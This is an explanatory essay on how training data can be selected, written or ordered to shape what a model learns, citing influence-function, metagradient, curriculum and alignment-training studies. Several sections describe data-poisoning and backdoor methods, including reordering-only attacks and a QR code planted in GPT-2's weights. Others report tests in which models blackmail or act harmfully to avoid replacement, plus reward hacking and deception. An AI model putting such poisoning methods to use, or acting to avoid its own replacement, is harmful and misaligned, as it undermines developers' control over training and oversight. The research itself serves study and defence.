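The teacher in these examples knows the learner's algorithm as well as the answer. For instance, suppose a teacher wants a learner to find the line y = 2x, and the learner fits lines of the form y = θx. If it uses ordinary least squares, the single point (1, 2) is enough. But many learners add a penalty for large weights, and choose θ to minimise

(θx − y)² + λθ²

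With one point, the solution is θ = xy / (x² + λ). If λ is 0.5, the point (1, 2) gives a slope of 1.33 instead of 2. The teacher can correct for this by using the false point (1, 3), which gives exactly 2. But if the learner actually uses ordinary least squares, that point gives a slope of 3. A teacher who has to be truthful could choose (10, 20), which gives 1.99 with the penalty and 2 without it. The slope is then slightly off if there is a penalty, but the teacher doesn't need to know as much about the learner.

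A teacher who doesn't know λ could teach a few points, ask the learner for a prediction and work out λ from the answer. A teacher who knows nothing about the algorithm can only try datasets and see how the trained models score. Zhu notes that finding the smallest dataset that teaches an exact target is NP-hard in general, so even a teacher with full knowledge probably has no method that stays fast on every large problem. There are practical solutions for some simple learners, including linear regression and support vector machines.

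An approximate model of the learner can still help. Zhu reports an experiment in which people learned to sort items into two categories. Those who trained on examples chosen with a model of human memory later sorted 72.5% of items correctly, compared with 69.8% for those who trained on random examples.

Developers of a neural network know it much better than any teacher knows a human student, because they have the code and can fix the starting weights and the order of the data. An outsider who plants poisoned examples usually has to guess some of these details.

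### One step of gradient descent

For a neural network, the calculation starts with a single update. Give each training example i an adjustable weight αᵢ, which multiplies its contribution to the loss, and let gᵢ be the gradient of its loss. The update is then

w′ = w − η (α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …)

Let Q be a target loss, which is low when the model does what the searcher wants. Q need not have anything to do with the training loss. Raising αᵢ a little moves the new weights w′ in the direction −ηgᵢ, so by the chain rule

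∂Q/∂αᵢ = −η gᵢ · ∇Q

The dot multiplies the two lists of slopes entry by entry and adds up the results. If the example's gradient points in roughly the same direction as the target's, training on the example lowers the target loss. If they point in opposite directions, it raises the target loss, even if the example is perfectly accurate. (Strictly, ∇Q is the gradient at w′, which is the same as at w if all the example weights start at zero.)

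The straight-line learner has two weights, m and c, so the numbers are easy to check. It starts from m = 0 and c = 0, and this time its loss is half the squared error. The searcher wants the line to pass through (3, 9) but can't train on that point. The target loss is Q = ½(3m + c − 9)², which starts at 40.5 with gradient (−27, −9). Now compare two accurate points from the curve y = x², using η = 0.01:

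(2, 4): gradient (−8, −4), predicted change −0.01 × 252 = −2.52

(−2, 4): gradient (8, −4), predicted change −0.01 × (−180) = +1.80

One training step on the first point actually changes Q by −2.48, and one on the second changes it by +1.82. The predictions are close because the step is small. With η = 0.5, the formula predicts that the first point will lower Q by 126, although Q starts at only 40.5. The actual change is −28.

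### From one step to a finished model

Influence functions extend this idea to a model that has finished training. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small datasets, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. Suppose training has reached the weights that minimise the average loss on n examples. Adding a small extra weight ε to example i shifts this minimum by about

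−ε H⁻¹gᵢ

where H, the Hessian, is a table of how quickly each slope changes as each weight changes. The effect on the target loss is therefore about −ε ∇Q · H⁻¹gᵢ. This is the one-step formula with H⁻¹ in place of the step size. An example has less effect in directions where the rest of the data hold the weights firmly in place. Deleting an example corresponds to ε = −1/n.

For the line fitted to all seven points of y = x², this correctly predicts that deleting the point at x = −2 will leave the slope at 0. For the point at −1, the predicted change in slope is −0.11 and the true change is −0.13. But for the point at −3, the predicted change is 0.54 and the true change is 1. That point is a seventh of the data and lies at the end of the range, so deleting it is not a small change.

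The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, and neither is true of most neural networks. H is also enormous, with a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights. Koh and Liang computed only its products with particular vectors, so they never had to write it out. In a digit classifier with 2,616 weights that had not finished converging, the predicted and actual effects of removing single examples still had a correlation of 0.86.

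They also used influence functions to design an attack. Their classifier, trained on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish, got 591 of 600 test images right. For each of the 591, they tried to alter one training image, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the retrained classifier would get that test image wrong. This worked for 335 (57%), and altering ten training images per test image worked for all but one. The attack was easier because they retrained only the top layer of the network, which makes the problem much like the simple ones where influence functions are accurate.

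### Slopes through a whole training run

A metagradient is the derivative of a trained model's score with respect to a choice made before training, such as the weight of one example. The calculation follows the training run step by step, so it works even if training doesn't reach a minimum.

A model with a single weight shows what happens along the way. Suppose the loss has constant curvature h, so that moving the weight by 1 changes the slope by h. If an example pushes the weight by 1 at some step, the next step pushes back by ηh and leaves 1 − ηh of the original push. After k further steps, (1 − ηh)ᵏ remains. If the example pushes equally at every step of a long run, its total effect is proportional to

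η (1 + (1 − ηh) + (1 − ηh)² + …) = 1/h

This is the H⁻¹ of the influence function, which explains why that formula works when training settles. But with η = 0.1 and h = 2, only about 1% of a single push remains after 20 steps. If the loss curves downwards, with h = −1, the push grows by 10% each step and is about 13,800 times as large after 100 steps. A real network has many directions of both kinds, and their curvature changes during training.

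*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) made this calculation practical for large models. Its algorithm, REPLAY, starts from the slopes of the score with respect to the final weights and works back through training, adding up what each step contributes. Storing everything that happened during training would take terabytes even for a small digit classifier, so REPLAY saves only a few states and reruns parts of the training to recover the others. This requires the training to be exactly repeatable.

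Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that computing one metagradient takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That one computation gives the searcher a slope for every training example. Measuring the slopes by changing one example at a time would take a separate training run for each.

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training, the metagradients were often infinite and mostly useless. The score changed so erratically with the data that the slope at one point did little to predict the score at nearby points. So they looked for versions of training in which the score changes smoothly. To test for this, they changed the data by a small amount, then by twice as much, and checked whether each weight kept moving in the same direction. For an image classifier, it helped to widen the network, shrink the last layer's output and move the layers that rescale the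 network's activity. The smoothest versions were almost as accurate as the best ordinary ones.

### Raising a score and wrecking a model

To select data, Engstrom and colleagues started with a random selection and computed the metagradient of the target loss for every example in the pool. Then, for a random fraction of the examples, they added a copy if the metagradient indicated that this would lower the loss, and removed one otherwise. They retrained and repeated the process.

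In one test, they used metagradients to choose from 270,679 examples for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights. They compared this with training on all the data and with LESS, an earlier method that also uses gradients to estimate which examples will help. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the scores were 41.2% for all the data, 41.8% for LESS and 42.5% for metagradients. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, they were 35.2%, 35.2% and 36.7%. The gains are modest, and the search showed signs of overfitting, since it adjusted a separate count for each example to suit only a handful of target examples.

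The method did better on DataComp, a competition whose entrants all use the same training procedure and choose data from the same pool of captioned images. At the competition's smallest scale, metagradient selection beat the previous leader by about as much as that leader had beaten randomly chosen data.

Engstrom and colleagues also reversed the goal, altering 1,000 of the 40,000 training images (2.5%) in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, to make the classifier as bad as possible on new images. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. Under the same rules, the best earlier attack had lowered it by less than one percentage point. They trained a new model from fresh random weights at every step of the search, so the altered images' effect doesn't depend on one set of starting weights.

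Earlier attacks were weak mostly because they searched poorly for poison. With the same kind of inner loop, a better outer loop found poison that did more than ten times as much damage. Before this result, one could reasonably have concluded that gradient descent largely ignores a small amount of bad data.

Engstrom and colleagues also compared metagradients with a grid search for finding a good schedule for the step size during training. The grid search tried more than 1,000 schedules. Fifty metagradient steps from a poor starting schedule did equally well. At three to five training runs per step, that is equivalent to roughly 150 to 250 runs. But a grid search can do all its runs at the same time, while each metagradient step has to wait for the previous one. The researchers don't recommend their method when there are only a few settings to tune. It is most useful when there are thousands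 of choices, as there are with data.

### One slope for each question

Metagradients can also help researchers find which data caused a behaviour. *Small edits, large models* (2026) used them on a model trained on 236 documents, some of which contained edits to Wikipedia by animal-welfare advocates. It ranked the documents by their influence on 80 questions about animal welfare. In each of five runs with different data orders, the ten most influential documents were all advocacy edits. For general questions about the same subjects, the advocacy edits were no more influential than expected by chance.

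Explaining many separate answers takes a lot of compute, because each needs its own backward pass through training. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute by measuring well-chosen combinations of questions and estimating the individual effects from them. A recipe searcher often doesn't need this method, because if its score is a single number, even an average over thousands of questions, one backward pass gives the slope of that score for every training example.

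### Writing data for almost any target

A searcher that can write new examples has more options than one that can only select from a pool. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write training data for another in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*. The first model paraphrased Wikipedia articles, and the second trained on the paraphrases. The researchers then used metagradients to reward each paraphrase according to how much it had helped to reach the target. Without metagradients, they would have had only one reward per dataset, which they say could make the search require thousands of times as much compute.

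The targets were deliberately odd. In one experiment, the writer learned to produce paraphrases that put a QR code into the weights of GPT-2, a small language model. After ordinary training on this text, the pattern of increases and decreases in a 21-by-21 block of weights formed the code. The paraphrases didn't have to contain the code, and nobody edited the weights directly.

This is strong evidence that gradient descent can produce outcomes that don't look natural. No developer would end up with a QR code in a model's weights by accident, yet the training procedure that put it there was ordinary. However, a pattern in 441 weights is a much simpler target than a complicated behaviour, and it can be measured exactly.

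The details of the learner also mattered a great deal in these experiments. The method worked when the metagradient took account of Adam, which rescales each weight's update, but failed when the researchers calculated the metagradient for plain SGD, even if they later trained the target model with Adam. For a single step of SGD, the metagradient is the dot product described above. In a smaller version of the task, where the goal was to draw the number 67 in a 6-by-7 block of weights, only a writer trained with metagradients through all 96 steps of Adam produced a perfect image, and it took two attempts.

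### Searching without slopes

Many methods select data without calculating the effect of training. *GIO* (Everaert and Potts, 2024) chooses examples whose distribution resembles that of a small target set. For English-to-French translation, a model trained on 14 million sentence pairs chosen this way from 35 million scored 42.2 on a standard measure of quality, compared with 41.8 for all the data and 41.4 for 14 million random pairs. But for English to German, none of the *GIO* selections beat the full dataset.

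Other search methods use only the scores of trained models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, searched for good sequences of selection steps, such as ranking examples by relevance, removing near-duplicates and keeping a random sample. Every sequence started from the same pool of 90,000 examples, and no step could write or change an example. Their method, AutoSelection, could fine-tune and test only 15 models.

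It first tries three sequences that keep a small, a medium and a large share of the pool. It then makes small edits to the best one, using a language model and a statistical model of past scores to help choose each edit. After four trials without improvement, it moves to a different starting point. The table shows average scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | All 90,000 examples | Random search over sequences | Best single selection step | AutoSelection |
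|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 17.91 | 17.72 | 18.83 | 19.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38.83 | 39.97 | 40.54 | 42.23 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.36 | 44.52 | 46.19 | 49.08 |

AutoSelection beat the best alternative by 0.90, 1.69 and 2.89 points. For two of the three models, random search over sequences did worse than using all the data. The best single step was different for each model, and for Llama it was taking a random subset.

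The order of the steps also made a difference. The researchers took a good sequence for the 1.5-billion-weight model and ran it and altered versions of it with three random seeds each. Swapping the first two steps lowered the average score by 0.93 points, and skipping the removal of near-duplicates lowered it by 0.67. These differences are only slightly larger than the variation between seeds.

AutoSelection's scores are probably a little too high, because the search picked its winners using the same four tests that produced the scores. The good sequence averaged 41.61 over the three seeds, which is below the winning score in each of the three searches on that model but above the best single step. On two graph-reasoning tests that the search had not used, AutoSelection came first for one model and second for the other two. So only part of the gain carries over to tests that did not guide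 the search.

### Where prediction fails

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to influence functions. The researchers wanted four language models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, to admit when a question has no reliable answer. They used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that should most encourage or discourage this, then doubled the weight of those examples or deleted them. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were the opposite of what was predicted.

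Keeping the questions in the same examples but rewriting the answers gave very different results. The models declined to reply more often when the new answers were refusals, and less often when the new answers gave a reply anyway. Only 2.5% of the data was rewritten, and rewriting examples picked with influence functions worked much better than rewriting random ones. Influence functions were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though they could not reliably predict the effect of changing an example's weight.

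Ilyas and Engstrom reported near-perfect predictions, but they calculated exact metagradients for smooth training runs, removed random examples and predicted the loss on particular test questions. Luo and colleagues approximated H, deleted the most extreme examples and measured how often the models declined to answer. Each of these differences makes prediction harder, and no experiment has yet separated their effects. Even the exact method's predictions became less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20% of the data instead of 1%. The effects of examples that work only in combination, like the clean and poisoned number lists, are especially hard to predict because the slope for each example depends on which others are present.

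Long training runs add another difficulty, because later updates can erase or magnify the effects of earlier ones. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Infusion, that used influence functions to alter training examples. It changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and in language models its effects faded with longer training. In Thrush and colleagues' proof for their method, the possible error also grows with the number of training steps.

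Data designed for one learner may work less well on another, but it often keeps much of its effect. When Engstrom and colleagues used their poisoned images in ordinary training instead of the smooth version, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so most of the damage carried over. Wu and colleagues took datasets from their search on a 1.5-billion-weight model and used them to fine-tune one with 7 billion weights. The datasets' rankings on the two models were similar, with a correlation of 0.82. A searcher could therefore run much of the search on a smaller model, but would still need to test the best candidates on the target model.

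Finally, every method here needs a score to optimise. Metagradients need one that changes smoothly with the model's weights. "Admits ignorance when it should" is not such a score, so Luo and colleagues used the probability that the model gave to suitable replies to 300 unanswerable questions. A black-box search can use any score, even one that does not change smoothly. For a quality such as good judgement, a searcher has to choose a stand-in, and a better search may find data that improve only the stand-in.

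People can sometimes teach a behaviour they can't measure. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, someone who wants a program to extract certain information from web pages may be unable to write a rule for what counts, but can still pick out very good examples. Anthropic's training examples of careful ethical advice are similar in this respect. Such a teacher has to judge what the learner will learn from the examples, and has no gradient to follow if that judgement is wrong.

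## Does the order of the data matter, and does later training undo it?

An agent that can't add or remove training examples may still be able to choose their order. Gradient descent computes each update from the current weights, which depend on the earlier examples, so swapping two examples can change the final weights.

Suppose a learner fits lines of the form y = θx. It starts from θ = 0, its loss is half the squared error, and η = 0.1. It sees two accurate points from the curve y = x², once each. An update on the point (x, y) adds 0.1 × x(y − θx) to θ, which gives

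(1, 1) then (2, 4): θ goes from 0 to 0.1 to 0.86

(2, 4) then (1, 1): θ goes from 0 to 0.8 to 0.82

Alone, the first point would eventually teach the slope 1 and the second the slope 2. The final slope is closer to 2 when (2, 4) comes last. For any two points A and B that would teach slopes t_A and t_B, the gap between the two orders is

θ(A then B) − θ(B then A) = η² x_A² x_B² (t_B − t_A)

If the same slope fits both points, their order makes no difference. Otherwise, the gap between the two orders shrinks with the square of the step size, while the updates shrink only in proportion to it. With η = 0.01, the two orders differ by 0.0004. But a real training run has many thousands of updates, and these small differences can add up.

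### Easy examples first

The best-known kind of curriculum, or deliberate order of training examples, goes from easy to hard. In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio and colleagues (2009) trained a network to sort small images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. They started with only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the full variety of shapes. Error was lowest when the network trained on the easy shapes for the first half of the allowed training time. A network trained on both sets mixed together did significantly worse, so the benefit didn't come only from the extra images in the easy set. Bengio and colleagues suggest that easy examples give gradient descent a smoother version of the problem, which guides it toward a better solution.

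Later results were less encouraging. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. In their main experiments, they tried 180 schedules for gradually enlarging the training set, adding images easiest first, hardest first, or in random order. The best of 180 schedules will look good partly by luck, so they compared it with the best of 180 groups of ordinary shuffled runs. None of the three orders was significantly better than ordinary training. Starting with easy images did help when they cut training from 35,200 updates to 1,760 or fewer, or when some labels were wrong.

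Language-model pretraining resembles those short runs in that a model may see most of its text only once. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 language models on up to 100 billion tokens and found that curricula could help. For three of the curricula, they took the data the model had seen up to its best point, shuffled it and trained again. Training on the shuffled data beat ordinary random training, so part of the gain came from leaving out the hardest text, but training on the same data in its original order did better still. This comparison somewhat favours the curricula, because the researchers chose three whose models had peaked early.

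*Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) orders examples by their estimated influence on the model. On small pretraining sets, this beat random order by up to 12.42 percentage points for one type of model and 4.62 for another. The benefit may not carry over to large models with plenty of data. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three curricula based on linguistic difficulty, and found that models went through the same learning phases under every ordering. The curricula made training more stable in small models, but this advantage shrank with model size.

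### Saving the best data for last

Developers more often order data by quality. Many leading language models go through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses better or more specialised data, according to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

Late data have an advantage because fewer updates follow to reduce their effect. But developers usually shrink the step size toward the end of training, so late examples also move the weights less. Suppose a learner has one weight, and each update with step size η removes a fraction η of the effect of every earlier update. If η stays at 0.1 for 100 updates, the last example has the most influence. If η falls steadily from 0.1 to 0.001, the 32nd example from the end has the most influence, about 19 times as much as the last.

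The same conflict appears in language models. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted text from worst to best and trained models with 1.5 billion weights. Sorting clearly beat shuffling when the step size (the learning rate) stayed constant, but the advantage shrank when the step size fell in the usual way. When they lowered the step size more gently and averaged the last few saved models, sorting raised the average benchmark score by 1.64%.

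Changing only the step-size schedule can reverse which order is best. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) trained a model on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on 21 billion more that included a fixed amount of mathematics. When the step size shrank throughout this second stage, introducing the mathematics earlier, mixed with web text, gave better predictions of mathematical text than saving it all for the end, but when the step size stayed constant, saving it for the end was best. The best results overall came from keeping the step size high when the mathematics arrived and shrinking it only near the end. This held in all 19 sets of runs that varied when the step size began to fall.

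In a similar result from the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), raising the share of curated text in the last 10% of training gave the best score when the step size had stayed high until then, but slightly lowered the score when the step size had been shrinking all along. The amount matters too. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), a high share of computer code helped if it began early in pretraining but hurt if it began late.

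A searcher can find the best position for specialised data without trying them all. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measures a finished model's loss on the batches it saw at each point in training. A low loss on a batch indicates that the model retained what it learned at that point. Putting specialised data where this loss was lowest gave the best results under every step-size schedule tested.

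### Reordering unaltered images

The order of the training data can hurt a model much more than it can help. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, damaged image classifiers without altering or adding any images. They trained a small stand-in network on the same data, ranked the images by its loss on them, and used that ranking to reorder the real network's training data.

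On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 90.5% accuracy on new images. Changing only the order of the batches, with the same images in each, lowered accuracy to between 78% and 80%. Regrouping the images so that each batch was no longer a random sample lowered it to close to chance. The networks in that experiment reached at most 31%, during the first pass through the data, before the regrouping began.

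The mathematics is a general version of the example with two points. Let g_j be the gradient for batch j at the starting weights, and H_j the Hessian for that batch. After one pass through the data, the weights are approximately

w_end ≈ w_start − η Σ g_j + η² Σ H_j g_k

The first sum is the same in any order, but the second depends on the order because it runs over every pair in which batch k comes before batch j. For the two points at η = 0.1, the first sum contributes 0.9 in both orders, and the second contributes −0.04 in one order and −0.08 in the other.

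Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor using only unaltered images, which they chose so that their combined gradient was close to the one that poisoned images would produce. With one of their two triggers, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer 91% of the time, compared with over 99% for a standard attack with altered images. With the other trigger, it did so only 34% of the time. This method chooses which images to use as well as when to use them, so it is partly data selection.

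The attacks also had limits. Changing the order of batches had almost no effect on a classifier of news articles, and little effect on the image classifiers when each pass drew a fresh sample of the data. No published work seems to demonstrate these attacks on a large language model. They would probably be harder there, because pretraining batches are much larger and each one averages over a great variety of text. Language models also still learned when the curricula sorted their text by difficulty.

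### Explaining the examples in advance

Data can also change what a model learns from later data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B, each on a different set of documents about how an AI should behave. Both sets described the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, but one explained them by a belief that things should be affordable and the other by a fondness for American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the model trained on the American culture documents took more pro-American positions on political questions.

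The mixture of characters from the discussion of emergent misalignment suggests why. In its formula, if two characters explain an example equally well, each gets a push proportional to its current weight. A thrifty character and a patriotic one could explain the cheese conversations equally well. But if the documents have already raised the thrifty character's weight from 1% to 10% and left the patriotic one's at 1%, the thrifty character gets ten times the push.

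Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, using tests similar to Anthropic's blackmail test, in which a model working as a company's email agent can do something harmful to avoid being replaced. Training on documents about self-preservation and then on examples of good behaviour lowered the rate of misaligned actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither stage alone lowered the rates nearly as much. Fine-tuning on examples that included written reasoning, without the documents, left them at 48% and 14%. With enough such examples, though, fine-tuning alone matched the combined training in the second model.

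These experiments show that the documents change what a model learns from fine-tuning. Li and colleagues report no runs with the two stages reversed, so the experiments don't establish whether the documents have to come first. A learner that used all its data together would end up with the same result in either order.

### Returning to what pretraining taught

Later training can weaken the effects of earlier data, and fine-tuning seems especially easy to undo. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion weights and saved copies during training. Training a later copy to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny.

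Ji and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, followed by up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster, and ended up less safe. Safety fell steeply at first and then levelled off, which they interpret as a return to the behaviour learned in pretraining. The fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

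Their explanation compares datasets to springs joined end to end, with larger datasets as stiffer springs, which stretch less under the same force. When further training disturbs the model, the damage to what it learned from each dataset is inversely proportional to the size of that dataset. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the effects of alignment degrade about a thousand times as fast as those of pretraining. This theory treats all the data as if the model learned them together, so it describes the effect of quantity and leaves open whether order matters.

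Effects of pretraining data can outlast extensive fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, and in some runs added about 1% of synthetic documents about AIs. They then tested how often the models chose a misaligned action over an aligned one in thousands of scenarios. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. All the models then went through the same further training, on more than two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After this training, and with a prompt that asked for good behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without the added documents.

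Documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate from 45% to 51% before the further training, but afterwards the model trained on them was better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. So even when the effect of early data lasts, a searcher can't assume it will stay in the same direction.

### Differences that appear only after more training

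Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, provide the clearest test of data order in language models. They copied a partly pretrained model with 1 billion weights and trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of one kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or discussions of harmful requests. They then used identical fine-tuning to teach all the copies to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, the copies trained on web text and safety text scored within about a point of each other on refusal, ability and following instructions.

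The next stage trained the models to give more helpful answers. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the copy that had ended pretraining on web text, but by only 24.0 in the one that had ended on safety text. To isolate the effect of order, the researchers trained two more copies on both safety text and web text, in opposite orders. Averaged over three tests, refusal fell by about 21 points when the safety text came last and by about 36 when it came first.

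The model trained on safety text was better protected but also refused more harmless requests. The protection was smaller when more pretraining had come before. It was 9.1 points when the safety text amounted to about 1% of the earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and almost nothing at 0.01%. By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that neither the share of poisoned documents nor their position in pretraining mattered much for a backdoor.

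Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, had a fixed amount of text about music to divide between pretraining and a later stage devoted to music. Moving some of it into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after the later stage, but better after further training on chemistry. This benefit from early data doesn't necessarily contradict Lu and colleagues' finding in favor of late data, because the model trained on the divided text saw music both early and late. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, a model that had its safety text first got only web text afterwards.

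The best time to introduce safety data in pretraining also depends on how the model will generate text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) began adding such data at the start, after 20% or after 60% of pretraining. With ordinary generation, the later starts often gave safer models. With a method that steers away from text the model marks as unsafe, adding the data from the beginning was best. A later start also meant less safety data in total, so these experiments don't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

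### Order compared with content

For most purposes, the content of the training data matters more than its order. Tice and colleagues found that adding about 1% more documents lowered a model's rate of misaligned choices by 36 points, and that adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Reordering the same data has usually produced much smaller gains in large language models, such as the 1.64% from sorting text by quality.

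Order matters most when the effect of a small dataset has to last through later training. The 15-point gap between Lu and colleagues' two orders is larger than the gap they found between safety text and web text. A searcher who scored those models before the last stage would probably have missed the 15-point gap, so searchers have to score models after all training is finished.

But reordering the data can't teach a model something that isn't in the data. In the example with two points, the final slope is always a weighted average of the starting slope and the slopes that each point would produce on its own, as long as the steps are small enough not to overshoot. Changing the order changes only the weights. A neural network is less constrained, as the ruined image classifiers show, but it is much easier to ruin a model by reordering its data than to teach it something specific that way.

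## Can AI agents find such data, and do they beat a blind sweep?

Metagradients and AutoSelection search for training data by a fixed procedure. Researchers now also use AI agents, language models that write code, launch training runs, read the results and decide what to try next. An agent can read papers, invent examples and change its approach partway through. Its advantage over trying recipes at random depends on how much the result of one training run helps predict the results of others.

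### Twenty-five decisions

Suppose a recipe involves 25 yes-or-no decisions about data, such as whether to include a certain source. The right choice on each decision adds one unit to the finished model's score, and the wrong choice subtracts one. The number of possible recipes is

2²⁵ = 33,554,432

and only one of them scores 25. A blind sweep that picks recipes at random gets all 25 decisions right once in 33,554,432 tries on average. An informed search can train one model on any recipe, then 25 more, each with a single decision reversed. If a reversal raises the score, the searcher keeps it. After 26 runs, the searcher knows the right answer to every decision.

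A blind sweep with the same budget would still find a decent recipe. The best of 26 random recipes typically gets about 17 decisions right, and the best of 1,000 gets 20 or 21. Informed search is therefore most useful for finding a recipe at the top of the range rather than just a good one.

The calculation assumes that scores are exact and that effects add up. Noisy scores are easier to deal with than effects that don't add up. If the scores from repeated runs of one recipe have a standard deviation of 2 units, testing one decision at a time gets about 6 of the 25 decisions wrong. Changing about half the decisions in every run, in a balanced pattern of 28 runs, gets only about 0.1 wrong on average, because every run then provides evidence about every decision.

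Interactions are harder to find, because some examples work only in combination, as the German number lists did. Testing all 300 pairs too would take 326 runs in total, and adding the 2,300 triples would take 2,626, still far fewer than 33 million. In the worst case, the score stays at zero unless all 25 decisions are right. The 26 runs then provide almost no information, and no search beats guessing unless the searcher can measure something besides the score or understands the learner well enough to work out the answer.

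### Agents against random choices

In *MM-DataLoop*, Peng, Ju and colleagues (2026) made one of the few direct comparisons of guided and random search. They fine-tuned a small model that handles images and text, and scored it by its average on five benchmarks. One guided search and two random searches started from the same recipe, and each tried eight new ones. In the guided search, a language model helped diagnose errors and propose changes, and the researchers also took part in the decisions. The guided search passed a preselected target of 62.86 on its sixth try, scoring 62.95, and neither random search reached it. However, the recipes tried in the random searches scored higher on average, and their scores varied less.

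The guided search found the model with the top score, which is what matters to a searcher who keeps only the best model. But it beat the target by 0.09 points, while three recipes that differed only in which examples the researchers had deleted at random scored up to 0.28 points apart. The random searches also weren't entirely blind, because they started from a recipe produced by 23 earlier rounds of the project. Each search had eight tries, which is too few to conclude much from the comparison.

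In *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs that choose pretraining documents. Each program could keep about 2.6% of a pool of 553 million documents. The agents tested their programs on small stand-in models and revised them over about 200 steps. The researchers compared the results with random selection and with several human-designed methods, including RegMix, which trains stand-in models on 128 random mixtures of topics and fits a formula to predict the best mixture. The table shows how well the trained models predicted held-out text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The agent's program in the table is the one it found by optimising this measure.

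| Model size | Random documents | RegMix | Agent's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 0.9484 | 0.9550 | 0.9475 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8529 | 0.8473 |
| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7848 | 0.7802 |
| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7401 | 0.7349 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7124 | 0.7065 |

The agent's program and a random sample of documents both beat every human-designed method at every size. The pool was already well filtered, and the held-out text came from the same pool, so a random sample probably resembled it more closely than any selection could. The agent's program also filled a third of its budget at random. A second program, optimised by an agent for a set of 22 tasks, scored 0.273 on those tasks at the largest size, compared with 0.261 for random documents, though its score varied by about 0.013 between runs.

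Meng and colleagues report no blind sweep, which would have generated hundreds of selection programs at random and kept the best one. Picking documents at random doesn't count as a sweep because it is a single recipe. RegMix comes closest, but it could only change the balance of topics, so it could produce fewer recipes than the agent could.

*CaliMem* (2026) reports that a basic agent of this kind did better than a random half of the data, and matched or beat the best human-designed recipe for each biological task. But the agent gave too much weight to its latest results and kept refining one strategy until it got stuck. In one case, rebalancing data that the agent had already filtered by confidence lowered the score from 0.860 to 0.853. Rebalancing might still help without that filter, but an agent that records it as a failure may never try it that way.

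The clearest win over random search is still AutoSelection's, by 2.0 to 4.6 points on the tests that guided it.

### Ten alignment failures

The largest experiment with agents is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time, in open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The behaviours were sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in documents, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

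For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any score. A monitoring model checked the code. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, a separate program scored it, and the agent posted the result for the others to read. Agents could choose both the data and the training method, but they couldn't use benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

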